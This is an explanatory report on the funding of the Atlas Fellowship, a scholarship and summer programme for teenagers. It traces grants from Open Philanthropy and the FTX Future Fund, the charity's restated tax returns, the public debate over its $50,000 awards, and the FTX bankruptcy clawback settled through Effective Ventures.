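# How the Atlas Fellowship Was Funded: Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the FTX Collapse

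## The fellowship, its two funders and the grants they announced

The Atlas Fellowship was a scholarship and residential summer programme for high school students, based in Berkeley, California. Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx started it in spring 2022. They announced on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, that they were offering about 100 students from across the world $50,000 each and a free place on the programme. They named two backers, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, both of which gave large sums to projects meant to protect humanity's long-term future. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the Future Fund, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. A year later, Atlas announced that it would run no more programmes.

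The two grantmakers announced four grants to Atlas, totaling $13.8 million. This figure is easy to misread because a funder's announcement, a transfer of money and a charity's recorded spending are different things and can fall in different years.

### Whom Atlas sought, and what it taught

Applicants could be up to 19 years old, provided they had not started college. On its website, the Atlas Fellowship (2023) listed signs of the ability it wanted, such as olympiad medals, original research or an SAT score of 1500 or above. Students without these could show their ability on the application's puzzles. The fellowship also wanted "agency", the habit of finding and pursuing one's own solutions without being told to, and a taste for ideas that challenge one's opinions. One application question asked whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy human food or human music.

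The Atlas Fellowship mostly taught students how to reason. In spring 2023, it told applicants that the year's core programme covered epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs and revising them on evidence), markets, mathematical modelling, agency and integrity. Students practised rough numerical estimates and learned to treat beliefs as probabilities. Electives included the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), machine learning, game theory, climate change and ending poverty. The Atlas Fellowship told readers of a forum for progress studies, a field concerned with how science and economies advance, that its working title had for a while been "Progress Fellowship".

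AI was a recurring topic in the fellowship, though it was not an AI safety course, at least on paper. The mission on Atlas's 2023 tax return, reproduced in Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*, was to help students apply reasoning tools to poverty, economic reform, the risks of advanced AI and existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects).

### Why these funders would pay for high school students

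Scholarships for teenagers are an indirect way to prevent a pandemic or an AI catastrophe. The founders wrote that many of the world's problems need able people, and that many of those people are still at school, spending their spare time trying to impress college admissions officers. A 17-year-old who learns about a neglected problem can still choose a degree and a career to address it, which is usually harder at 35.

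Open Philanthropy said its first grant was meant to help the students pursue "highly impactful careers", as part of its work to enlarge the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. Its grants database lists all three of its Atlas grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Good Ventures, the foundation that gives away Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, describes the same first grant as support for people working to improve the long-run future. Under either description, the funder was paying to develop future researchers and policy staff, and it would take many years to learn whether the students took up such work.

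Atlas described itself rather differently. In its 2023 announcement, it stressed that it selected students for rationality, intelligence and agency, and did not screen for agreement with the organisers' values. It aimed to help students develop intellectually and as entrepreneurs, not to change their career plans. Atlas drew inspiration from effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, but hoped to go beyond that community. Both accounts can be true if a fair share of very able students choose to work on AI or pandemics unprompted once they have heard the arguments. The fellowship ran for two summers, which was too short to settle whether they do.

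The Future Fund also backed Atlas because it could grow. In its launch post, the Future Fund (2022) asked for "massively scalable projects", meaning ones that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. Four months later, its staff said they were somewhat disappointed that applicants had proposed enormous budgets. They wanted projects that started small and could grow once they showed results, and they singled out Atlas as a new project that clearly fitted. Vollmer later wrote that he had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year. Five hundred awards at the 2022 rate would have cost $25 million a year, before food, housing or teachers, so a plan like that needed funders willing to consider spending on this scale.

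### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell Labs, a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures. Its main funders are Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By August 2019 it had made about 650 grants worth $857 million, and it has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its grant pages say that it "recommended" a grant, which means that it chose the recipient, but the payment may have come from an organisation with another name.

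### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund launched publicly at the end of February 2022, a month before Atlas did. It was part of the FTX Foundation. Most of the foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. Nick Beckstead, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. They planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could in principle give $1 billion. Their areas of interest included the safe development of AI.

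The Future Fund moved quickly, and in an update at the end of June it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Future Fund, 2022). Its staff chose Atlas for $5 million themselves, rather than through the fund's open call for applications or the outside "regrantors" to whom it had given budgets, and listed it among five of their largest grants of that kind. They had expected that the best of these staff-led projects would mostly find money elsewhere anyway. Atlas fits that expectation, since Open Philanthropy committed the same amount at about the same time.

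Aschenbrenner publicised the fellowship on Twitter on 29 March 2022 and credited the Future Fund with funding it. Marginal Revolution's *For high schoolers* (2022) reproduced the post. He became Atlas's president in April 2023, after the fund had ceased to exist.

### The four grants

| Funder | Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | $5,000,000 | Summer programme and scholarships | Via the Centre for Effective Altruism |
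| Future Fund | Listed by the end of June 2022; no award date given | $5,000,000 | Scholarships for educational opportunities and a summer programme | No intermediary named |
| Open Philanthropy | December 2022 | $1,800,000 | General support | No intermediary named |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $2,000,000 | General support | No intermediary named |

Open Philanthropy's three grants total $8.8 million. The April 2023 date is the award date given in Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023). The Future Fund's update gives no date for its grant, but the fund must have committed by the launch in March, when Atlas and Aschenbrenner were both already naming it as a backer. "General support" means Atlas could use the money for any part of its work.

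The first grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups and was then a project of the Effective Ventures (EV) charities. Atlas was too new to take the money easily itself. Its first tax return covers a period starting on 4 April 2022, according to Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, and PlainCharity dates its ruling as a tax-exempt charity to September of that year. New projects often receive grants through an established charity until they have their own tax-exempt status.

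### Announcements, earmarks and payments

An announced grant is a funder's public statement that it has decided to give, and the money usually follows, but not always. The MIT Media Lab (2022) had advertised a student fellowship, supported by the Future Fund, with full stipends and tuition. After the FTX bankruptcy, it told applicants that the fellowship would not have that support in 2023/2024. Lists of grants can also change without notice. In a comment on the Future Fund's launch post, one reader asked what had happened to a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which had been on the fund's website at the end of August 2022 but was no longer there.

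An earmark is money that one charity holds and has set aside for another project. When Open Philanthropy sent $5 million for Atlas through the Centre for Effective Altruism, the money would have gone into EV's accounts first. EV could then have passed it on to Atlas or paid Atlas's bills directly. If EV paid the bills, the money would have funded Atlas without appearing as income on Atlas's tax return.

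US charities report their larger grants to other organisations on their tax returns, so readers can check the announced grants against actual payments. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which collects those entries, lists $11.3 million in payments to Atlas in 2023 and 2024. The payers were Factor Philanthropy ($4.1 million), National Philanthropic Trust ($3.98 million), the US arm of Effective Ventures ($3 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($180,000). Neither Open Philanthropy nor FTX is listed as a payer.

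Grantable does not list the original donors behind these payments. National Philanthropic Trust, which specialises in holding and paying out money on the advice of donors, paid Atlas exactly $3.8 million in 2023. That is the sum of Open Philanthropy's two later grants, so it is reasonable to guess that the money came from Open Philanthropy. The source of the $3 million from Effective Ventures is less clear. The payment is $2 million less than the grant that went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the entry does not show whether Effective Ventures had already spent the difference on Atlas's behalf, whether the rest arrived by another route, or whether this was Open Philanthropy's money at all.

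### Why neither $10 million nor $13.8 million will do

The most often repeated figure is $10 million. An EA Forum reference page breaks it down as $5 million from each funder "as of July 2022". This correctly counts what the two had announced by that date, but leaves out the $3.8 million that Open Philanthropy added later. The page also says Atlas had "received" the money, which the announcements can't establish, given that Atlas did not yet have its tax-exempt ruling.

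The four announced grants total $13.8 million, but that is not the amount Atlas kept. A host charity may have held some of the money and spent it on Atlas's costs. Another $5 million came from a group that went bankrupt within the year, which exposed that money to a clawback, a demand by a bankruptcy estate that a recipient return what it received before the collapse.

Atlas reported a total of $13,183,568 in contributions on its tax returns for 2022 to 2024, according to data that Siviq republishes. The similarity to $13.8 million is probably wholly or mostly a coincidence, because the reported total covers gifts from every donor and would leave out anything a host charity spent directly. The total is also a gross figure, so it doesn't show whether Atlas later had to return any of the gifts.

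### The Form 990, and scholarships recorded before anyone draws on them

Those returns are the best public evidence on Atlas's finances, but they need careful reading. A US charity reports its income, spending, assets and debts each year on Form 990. Atlas uses accrual accounting, so it records income when a donor commits the money and an expense when it takes on the obligation, even if the cash moves at a different time.

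Take a student who wins $50,000 in summer 2022 and asks for $10,000 of it in 2024 to pay for a course. Atlas records the whole award as an expense in 2022 and, since it has paid nothing yet, the same sum as a debt, under "grants payable". In 2024 its cash falls by $10,000 and so does the debt. No new expense appears that year. (The sums on the return are slightly below face value, because Atlas booked the awards at net present value, which counts a dollar due later as worth a little less than a dollar today.)

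Two sets of figures for 2022 show how much difference this makes. The return that the tax authorities received in November 2023, summarised in Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*, puts Atlas's spending that year at $3.53 million. It lists a surplus of $3.09 million and assets of $3.16 million, which implies almost no debts. The later figures on Siviq put spending at $8.11 million and debts at $4.64 million, both about $4.6 million higher. The most likely explanation is that the first version left out scholarships that Atlas had promised but not yet paid and the second included them, in which case the increase need not reflect any additional payments to students.

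The figure for 2022 contributions also rose by $1.84 million, from $6.59 million to $8.43 million. The increase is close to the $1.8 million Open Philanthropy awarded in December 2022, so Atlas may have first recorded that grant when it received the cash and later moved it back to the month it was promised.

By 2024 the effect had reversed. Atlas had stopped running programmes but was still paying students who asked for their scholarship money. Its scholarships payable fell from $3.15 million to $1.64 million over the year, as it cleared about $1.5 million of what it owed students. None of that appears in its grant expenses for 2024, which consisted of a single $10,000 grant to a Swiss nonprofit.

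## How the 2022 money was spent, and the dispute over $50,000 scholarships

Atlas awarded about $6.1 million in 2022 but had paid out only about a quarter of it by the end of the year. Its first tax return for that year left out the unpaid awards, and so understated its expenses and overstated its net assets.

### What students won

The Atlas Fellowship had announced about 100 awards of $50,000, and these took up most of the money. A branch for students in India offered about 20 awards of $12,000. Atlas also offered 500 finalists $1,000 and five books each, and promised a $1 million fund that fellows could apply to for their own projects.

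Atlas told winners to treat the $50,000 as professional development funding. They could spend it on tuition, textbooks, technology, work travel or living costs during an unpaid internship. Atlas would hold the money in trust until the student turned 18. After that, the student could request part of it each year and receive whatever was left after their degree, or take the whole sum at once. Yearly requests helped limit "scholarship displacement", in which a college cuts its own financial aid because a student has won money elsewhere.

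The lump-sum option made the restrictions look rather weak. When a co-founder wrote on a forum that the scholarship was for educational purposes only, readers replied that nobody seemed to check what a student did with the $50,000 once it reached their bank account. Many students seem to have used the slower route, since, according to Impala, Atlas's 2024 payments went to winners who submitted requests for approved academic or professional expenses.

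Atlas ran five 11-day programmes in 2022, with between 8 and 31 students in each. Its website listed four sessions between 12 June and 25 August at Piedmont Commons, next to the University of California's Berkeley campus, and the fifth programme took place in the UK. Atlas reported a total of 106 students on its tax return, but the web page that carries Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023) gives a figure of 111 fellows from 18 countries, perhaps because five winners never attended a programme.

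### Two versions of the 2022 accounts

The first version of the accounts comes from Cause IQ and the second from Impala.

| | First version | Second version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $6,588,885 | $8,428,885 | +$1,840,000 |
| Total income | $6,618,077 | $8,462,660 | +$1,844,583 |
| Total spending | $3,532,150 | $8,111,829 | +$4,579,679 |
| Assets at year end | $3,160,305 | $4,987,976 | +$1,827,671 |
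| Debts at year end | $74,378 | $4,637,145 | +$4,562,767 |
| Net assets at year end | $3,085,927 | $350,831 | −$2,735,096 |

(The debts and net assets in the first version follow from its other figures, since a new charity starts with nothing.)

The second version is almost certainly a revision of the 2022 accounts, although Impala labels it "2023". Intellispect has a separate return for 2023, with income of $4,906,643 and spending of $4,456,125, so Atlas's net assets grew by $450,518 that year. They ended the year at $801,349, so they must have started it at $350,831, which is exactly the second version's closing figure. If Atlas had started 2023 with the first version's $3.09 million, it would have finished the year with more than $3.5 million. Lucidodata, another database of charity tax returns, also dates the larger figures to 2022.

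So Atlas appears to have restated its 2022 return, but Grantable still shows the first version. A reader who added Grantable's 2022 figure to Impala's "2023" figure would count the first summer twice and conclude that Atlas had spent $11.6 million over two years.

The balance sheet on Impala supports the idea that Atlas was adding its unpaid awards. It lists $4,562,768 in grants payable, which accounts for the whole increase in debts, apart from a $1 rounding difference.

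The extra $1,840,000 in contributions equals the amount the second version lists as receivable, meaning donors had promised it but not yet paid it. This is consistent with most of it being the Open Philanthropy grant that Good Ventures dates to December 2022, though that leaves $40,000 unexplained and the balance sheet does not identify the donors.

Atlas's finances at the end of 2022 were much tighter than the first version suggested. It had $2.6 million in cash and owed $4.56 million in grants, so on its own books it was relying on money still to come to cover scholarships it had already awarded. Without the promised $1.84 million, its debts would have exceeded its assets by about $1.5 million. This wasn't an emergency, since few students would want all their money at once, and another charity may have been holding more for Atlas.

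### What the first summer cost per student

Dividing the restated spending by the 106 students on the tax return gives about $76,500 each.

| Spending in 2022 | Amount | Per student |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, including scholarships | $6,106,500 | $57,600 |
| Offices, premises and IT | $661,955 | $6,200 |
| Salaries and benefits | $170,628 | $1,600 |
| Fees to outside firms | $167,414 | $1,600 |
| Advertising | $162,483 | $1,500 |
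| Depreciation | $18,822 | $200 |
| Other | $824,027 | $7,800 |
| Total | $8,111,829 | $76,500 |

The $57,600 in grants per student is more than a fellow could win because it includes grants to people who never attended a programme, such as finalists. The remaining $18,900 per student paid for everything else. That is about $1,700 for each of the programme's 11 days, but it also covered setting up a charity, advertising around the world and assessing applicants. Food and flights are probably in the "other" line, since none of the named categories fits them well.

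Three-quarters of the grants were still unpaid at the end of the year, so Atlas had paid out at most about $1.5 million, up to $500,000 of which may have gone to finalists. This is consistent with one fellow's account from early 2023 that many fellows they knew had not touched their money, some had spent a few thousand dollars, and others had paid for a first semester of college.

The true cost may have been higher than $76,500, because Open Philanthropy's first grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some expenses may not appear in Atlas's accounts. Atlas reported 11 employees and $170,628 in salaries for 2022, or about $15,500 per employee. That is very little for Berkeley, even allowing for a part-year and temporary summer staff, which suggests that somebody else was also paying them.

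The payment from Effective Ventures that Grantable lists was $2 million smaller than that grant. If Effective Ventures had spent the whole difference on the first summer, the cost would rise to about $95,000 per student. There's no direct evidence that it did, so $76,500 is best read as the cost per student that Atlas itself recorded.

### The argument of February 2023

Open Philanthropy's December grant set off a public argument about whether the fellowship was worth the money. On 4 February 2023, the EA Forum user Sparcalum2 asked why 100 high school students needed $50,000 each. The post drew 89 comments. Sparcalum2 disclosed that Atlas had rejected their application and that they had friends among the fellows.

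Critics of the scholarships argued that each fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000, while existing camps found very able teenagers without paying them. They also argued that a smaller award would attract nearly the same applicants, and that many of the winners came from families that could afford college anyway. They concluded that the money would do more good elsewhere, for example by preventing malaria.

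The critic put the prizes at $6.74 million: $5 million for the main scholarships, $240,000 for India, $500,000 for finalists and $1 million for the project fund. This was a good estimate for someone working without accounts. Atlas recorded $6.1 million in grants, and the most likely reason for the gap is that it hadn't given away the whole project fund by December. The recorded $76,500 per student is also only a little below the critic's range, and any costs Effective Ventures paid would raise it.

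### Would cheaper camps have done as well?

SPARC and ESPR are free summer camps that teach reasoning to mathematically talented teenagers. The critic, who had attended SPARC, wrote that the camps had run for nearly a decade and that many of their alumni went on to universities such as MIT, Stanford and Oxford. If Atlas was drawing on the same pool of people, it was paying a lot for students the camps could reach anyway.

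Some of Atlas's defenders conceded that the camps might be better value, but mainly replied that a few people account for most of the good any such programme does. One commenter argued that it could be worth an extra $45,000 to attract one student from the top 1% by potential, even if the same money would bring in ten from the top 5%. Another thought that if experienced founders and funders believed the fellowship might produce $500 million of value, it was worth testing for a few years before judging it.

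This reasoning holds only if Atlas can spot those exceptional students at 17 and change what they do. The second condition is harder to meet, because the most able students are also the most likely to succeed without help. One sceptic argued similarly that a young person with a promising project could probably find money for it elsewhere in the effective altruism community. A researcher who had eventually won such a grant disagreed, at least about the early stages. They had got the money only once they had a fairly clear research direction, and would have written a very awkward application before that.

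### Scholarships or malaria nets

The critic's bluntest argument was that $50,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, would save more than ten lives, and that the full cost of a fellow would save more than 20. The second figure looks a little high. The first implies roughly $5,000 per life, and at that rate the $76,500 full cost of a fellow would save about 15 people and the whole 2022 budget about 1,600.

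The fullest answer came from a fellow whom Atlas had later hired to help teach at two of the programmes. They guessed that about 60 of the students planned to study computer science, mathematics or something close to it. The world had fewer than 500 full-time researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, so even a handful of recruits would noticeably add to the field. If three of those 60 joined because of Atlas, the first summer would have cost about $2.7 million per extra researcher. Someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people may find that cheap, while someone who doubts it may object that the same sum could have prevented more than 500 deaths from malaria.

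The same fellow predicted that the 2022 students would together save more than 2,000 lives, but admitted that the evidence was anecdotal. At $5,000 per life, $10 million would save about 2,000 lives, so the fellow was predicting, without an independent estimate, that Atlas would do at least as well as the malaria charity. The fellow also thought it would take five to ten years to find out.

### Did the winners need the money?

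The critic had heard from friends that many fellows had parents who could already pay for college. A fellow responded by citing a poll by Jonas Vollmer. Of 50 to 60 respondents, 7 had parents paying for everything and 9 already had a full scholarship. Another 36 thought a full scholarship would help their career or let them borrow less, and 23 said they could attend a better college if money were no concern.

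Taken at face value, the poll is fairly strong evidence against the critic, since only 12% to 14% of respondents had parents covering the full cost. But the question was about who would benefit from a full scholarship, and one reply pointed out that students had a reason to say yes if they thought there was even a small chance that Atlas would offer one. Roughly half the fellows did not answer, and those who were short of money had more reason to respond. The fellow who cited the poll accepted that this was possible, and added that among fellows they had spoken to, 12 could not easily afford college and 5 could. This was a sample of friends, so it only modestly strengthens the case. It still seems likely that most fellows had some financial use for the award and that a sizeable minority did not need it for tuition.

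Several defenders thought tuition was the wrong test. Most large scholarships can only go towards college fees, whereas an Atlas Fellow could pay for research, a private tutor, a small project or travel to a conference. One fellow, whose family could afford full fees, was considering a year of possibly unpaid work at a company abroad and doubted that their parents would have funded it. This is the best argument for giving a well-off student $50,000, because rich parents are not always willing to pay for an unusual plan.

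The argument that the scholarships were meant to give young people freedom fits poorly with Atlas's rule that the money be spent on academic expenses. One commenter asked why the rule existed if freedom was the purpose, and the person who had made the argument conceded the point.

### Why $50,000 and not $25,000?

The critic suspected that $25,000 would have attracted 80% to 90% of the same applicants, and that an unconditional $5,000 might have done just as well. If the guess about $25,000 was right, Atlas could have halved the main awards and used the $2.5 million saved to fund another 100 students at the lower rate. The larger award would make sense only if the 10% to 20% of applicants lost by halving it included an unusually large share of the best candidates.

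Nobody in the discussion had data on this. One of the critic's sharpest opponents would have chosen an award of $10,000 to $30,000, but pointed out that the complaints conflicted, because if winners are rich, it takes more money to get their attention. Another reply instead suggested that a smaller prize would be a better filter for commitment, since a large one might attract people who cared mostly about the cash without putting anyone off.

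The fellow who had taught at Atlas also saw a benefit in how a large award affected everyone who applied. The application asked students to analyse an essay on the risks of AI and build a counterargument, and $50,000 gave them a strong reason to do it carefully. This would matter if Atlas reached many strong students who had never thought about AI risk, though large awards would be an expensive way to get people to read an essay.

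Open Philanthropy's communications officer also answered a question about a possible conflict of interest in the first grant. The officer wrote that the investigator had followed the organization's relationship disclosure policy, and that decision-makers had reviewed the disclosure and approved the investigator to continue.

Vollmer commented that he did not plan to respond to the post because he didn't want to reward the way it had made private material public, though he liked thoughtful criticism in principle. Fellows and outsiders therefore had to guess why Atlas had chosen $50,000. In April, Atlas advertised the 2023 scholarship at $10,000.

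## What happened to the FTX grant after the bankruptcy

The FTX Future Fund announced $5 million for Atlas. About half of it seems to have reached the US charity of Effective Ventures (EV), which later repaid it to the FTX estate. The Future Fund may never have paid the other half.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November 2022, eleven weeks after Atlas's last Berkeley session ended. The Future Fund's staff resigned that day or the day before. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) puts the resignation on Thursday 10 November, while Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, gives the 11th, perhaps because of time zones. In their statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, the staff wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable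 to honour many commitments.

### Promised money and money already in the bank

Some grantees lost money they were counting on. Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD at Cambridge in October 2022 after the Future Fund promised him $158,000, but none of it had arrived by November. Howcroft reported that his college gave him until the end of January to find replacement funding, and that he left the next day.

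Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. In February 2023, FTX's new management asked everyone who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and warned that it might sue those who didn't. One American grantee with more than $150,000 was already trying to give it back. A bankruptcy lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him, and that many planned to "sit tight".

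A grantee could face both problems at once if its donor paid in instalments. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that ProPublica received the first instalment in February 2022 and learned after the collapse that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. It therefore stood to lose the later instalments and perhaps have to return the first.

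### Why an estate can take back a gift

If a company owes its customers $100 million, has only $60 million and gives $10 million to a charity, its customers are left with $50 million to share, even if the charity acted honestly. US bankruptcy law therefore lets the estate cancel some of the transfers a company made before it failed and use the money to pay creditors.

The main provision for recovering gifts is section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, which covers transfers made in the two years before the filing. The estate can cancel a transfer if the company meant to cheat its creditors. Even without that intent, it can cancel a transfer if the company was insolvent at the time and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. Recipients who acted in good faith can keep money only to the extent that they gave value for it, and the Code defines value as property, or the settling or securing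 of a debt. A charity does not give the donor value in this sense by spending a donation on a summer programme.

The Code protects many ordinary donations to charities from the insolvency rule, but only when the donor is an individual. The FTX Foundation's grants came from several bank accounts, some of which mixed customers' money with the companies' own, according to the court-appointed examiner's report, *FTX Examiners Initial Report Filed with Delaware Bankruptcy Court May 23 2024* (Cleary, 2024). The estate's lawyers still had to establish that the grant money came from the FTX companies, and this was part of what they negotiated with recipients.

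Howcroft mentions a shorter window of 90 days. That limit comes from section 547, which covers payments to existing creditors shortly before a bankruptcy, and it would have reached back only to mid-August 2022. An estate can also use other sections. FTX Trading's *Complaint for Avoidance and Recovery of Transfers* (2023), a suit against five people and two companies, invoked sections 547 and 548, along with section 544, which lets an estate use state law that often reaches back four years.

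The route the money took also matters. Under section 550, once the estate has cancelled a transfer, it can collect from the first recipient. But someone who got the money from that recipient can keep it if they gave value, acted in good faith and did not know that the estate could cancel the original transfer.

If FTX paid EV and EV then paid Atlas, EV was the obvious target. EV might have argued that it was a mere conduit, like a bank passing on a wire transfer, but that is a difficult argument for a charity with real control over the money. Atlas could have argued that it gave EV value by taking on an obligation to run the programme, though it's hard to say whether a court would have agreed. If FTX paid Atlas directly, Atlas was the first recipient and did not have this extra defence.

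### Why so many charities settled

A charity that fought the estate risked spending a lot on lawyers and then having to repay the gift anyway. It would also have had to defend keeping money that might have belonged to FTX's customers.

The estate's lawyers contacted more than 300 nonprofits that had received a total of over $200 million. Cleary reported that more than 50 had returned about $70 million without litigation. That is about a third of the money from about a sixth of the organisations, which fits the lawyers' decision to start with the largest gifts. Stanford University, which had received more than $5.5 million, agreed to return its gifts "in their entirety", according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) reported that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation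 also settled before the estate sued it.

Small grantees had a better chance of keeping their money, because the lawyers concluded that recovering the smallest gifts would probably cost more than it brought in. The cutoff they used is unclear. *FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post about the work of Open Philanthropy's legal team, mentions many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

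Waiting also risked a lawsuit. An estate generally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue. As that deadline approached in November 2024, the FTX estate filed over thirty cases in a few days, several of them against nonprofits and political committees, according to White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry. The estate had also sued Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, for $508,000 over a Future Fund grant. In July 2025 it added Manifold's sister charity to the case and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reported that the case was still unresolved in September 2026.

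### The Effective Ventures settlements

EV consisted of a British charity and an American one. The forum user barkbellowroar noted, citing the British charity's accounts, that the two had operated as separate organisations since June 2022. Each made its own settlement. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX asked the bankruptcy judge in November 2023 to approve the American charity's settlement. A month later, *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) announced that both charities had settled.

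The British and American charities together paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, later put the British charity's share at $4,246,503. That leaves $22.54 million for the American charity, the figure commenters also gave when discussing the court papers under a post by the forum user Habryka.

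The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate agreed not to pursue. One commenter thought this part of the estate's case was much weaker. The 2018 transfers were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it was less clear that Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had been insolvent then. The same commenter thought EV had most likely concluded it had no workable defence for the 2022 money. EV may instead have expected to do better in court but thought a fight would look too bad.

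The link to Atlas comes from a comment in the same discussion that summarises document 3745, the court filing on the American settlement. Most of the $22.54 million was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, which advises large donors. The comment lists $2.5 million for Atlas and about $750,000 each for two other projects. Because this account is second-hand, the $2.5 million is less certain than the settlement totals, but the discussion's overall sum was correct, which is some reason to trust the breakdown.

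According to the filing, many of the smaller organisations to which EV had passed money would have been uneconomical to sue and might have had additional defences. In any case, section 550 allows an estate to recover the same money only once, so the estate could not demand the $2.5 million from Atlas once EV had repaid it in full.

### How EV could repay the money without leaving Atlas short

EV said in the discussion that it had already secured the money for the settlements and that none of its projects would need to set aside more money. Atlas was a separate charity by then, so this assurance may not have covered it. But according to another comment, which gave no reason, Atlas would not have a budget shortfall.

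Repaying the $2.5 million grant in full while keeping Atlas's budget intact would take $2.5 million from another source, regardless of how much Atlas had already spent. For example, if Atlas had spent $1 million when FTX collapsed, EV could return the remaining $1.5 million but would need another $1 million to complete the repayment. Atlas would then need $1.5 million to replace the money it had still planned to spend.

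EV said that all the money for the settlements had either originally come from FTX or been set aside with the knowledge and support of its original donor. It did not name the donor. Habryka guessed Open Philanthropy, but nobody in the discussion confirmed this. Open Philanthropy awarded Atlas $1.8 million for general support a month after the bankruptcy, which could have filled part of the gap in Atlas's own budget. Atlas may also have needed less money, since it offered much smaller scholarships in 2023.

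### The other $2.5 million

The simplest explanation for the missing half is that the Future Fund never paid it. The $2.5 million in the court filing is half of the announced grant, so the fund may have planned to pay in two equal instalments and not yet paid the second when FTX collapsed. A related foundation did spread its grant payments to ProPublica over several years.

The Future Fund had probably not paid two of its larger grants in full either. Kahn reported that the fund had awarded $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, or $28.9 million together. The two EV charities received only $26.8 million from FTX in all of 2022, and some of that was for Atlas and other projects. This comparison assumes that Longview received all of its money through EV.

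Alternatively, the Future Fund could have paid the second half directly to Atlas, especially after Atlas's tax-exempt ruling in September 2022. Atlas would then have faced its own clawback demand, and a charity that expects to repay $2.5 million would normally record it as a debt. The restated accounts for the end of 2022 show only $74,377 of debts apart from unpaid grants. This makes a direct payment less likely but does not rule it out, since a charity that thinks it might defeat a claim can mention it in a note to the accounts instead.

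The other $2.5 million of the grant could also have gone through EV's British charity. Atlas ran one of its 2022 programmes in the UK, and the $4.2 million that the British charity repaid could include that amount. The comment on document 3745 covered only the American settlement. If the rest of the grant did go through Britain, EV repaid the whole $5 million.

Non-payment still seems more likely, mainly because it explains the even split without needing a second route.

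### Checking against Atlas's reported income

Atlas reported $8.43 million in contributions for 2022 in its restated accounts. Open Philanthropy's two grants that year came to $6.8 million, so one can add different possible amounts of FTX money to the grants and see which total is closest to $8.43 million.

| FTX money in Atlas's accounts | Total with Open Philanthropy's $6.8 million | Reported contributions compared with this total |
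|---|---|---|
| None | $6.8 million | $1.63 million higher |
| $2.5 million | $9.3 million | $0.87 million lower |
| $5 million | $11.8 million | $3.37 million lower |

The $2.5 million row is the closest, but this is weak evidence because Atlas's accounts would leave out anything EV spent on its behalf, and might also leave out money EV still held at the end of the year. If Open Philanthropy's first grant went through EV's American charity, as the FTX money apparently did, that charity received $7.5 million for Atlas. Grantable lists only $3 million in payments from it to Atlas. The other $4.5 million would more than explain the gap in the last row.

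The first row could also be right. EV might have kept the FTX money in its own accounts until it repaid the estate, while other donors gave Atlas the remaining $1.63 million. The estate's lawyers gave Cleary a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX companies, and the entries for Atlas and the two EV charities would probably show how much of the $5 million FTX actually paid.

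## The smaller programme of 2023 and the closure

Atlas spent $4.5 million in 2023, a little over half of what it had spent in 2022. The drop came entirely from the smaller scholarship. Spending on everything else rose, although fewer students came.

The main scholarship dropped from $50,000 to $10,000. Atlas ran three programmes instead of five, all in Berkeley and lasting 9 to 11 days. Attendance fell from 106 students to 88. The 2023 tax return, which Intellispect reproduces, lists scholarships for 99 fellows and 134 finalists, although Atlas had advertised up to 100 of each.

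### What a student cost in 2023

The 2022 figures below are the restated ones on Impala.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, including scholarships | $6,106,500 | $1,021,425 |
| Offices, premises and IT | $661,955 | $1,318,754 |
| Salaries and benefits | $170,628 | $734,252 |
| Fees to outside firms | $167,414 | $233,020 |
| Advertising | $162,483 | $62,851 |
| Depreciation | $18,822 | $35,445 |
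| Travel and other | $824,027 | $1,050,378 |
| Total spending | $8,111,829 | $4,456,125 |
| Spending per student attending | $76,500 | $50,600 |
| The same, without grants | $18,900 | $39,000 |

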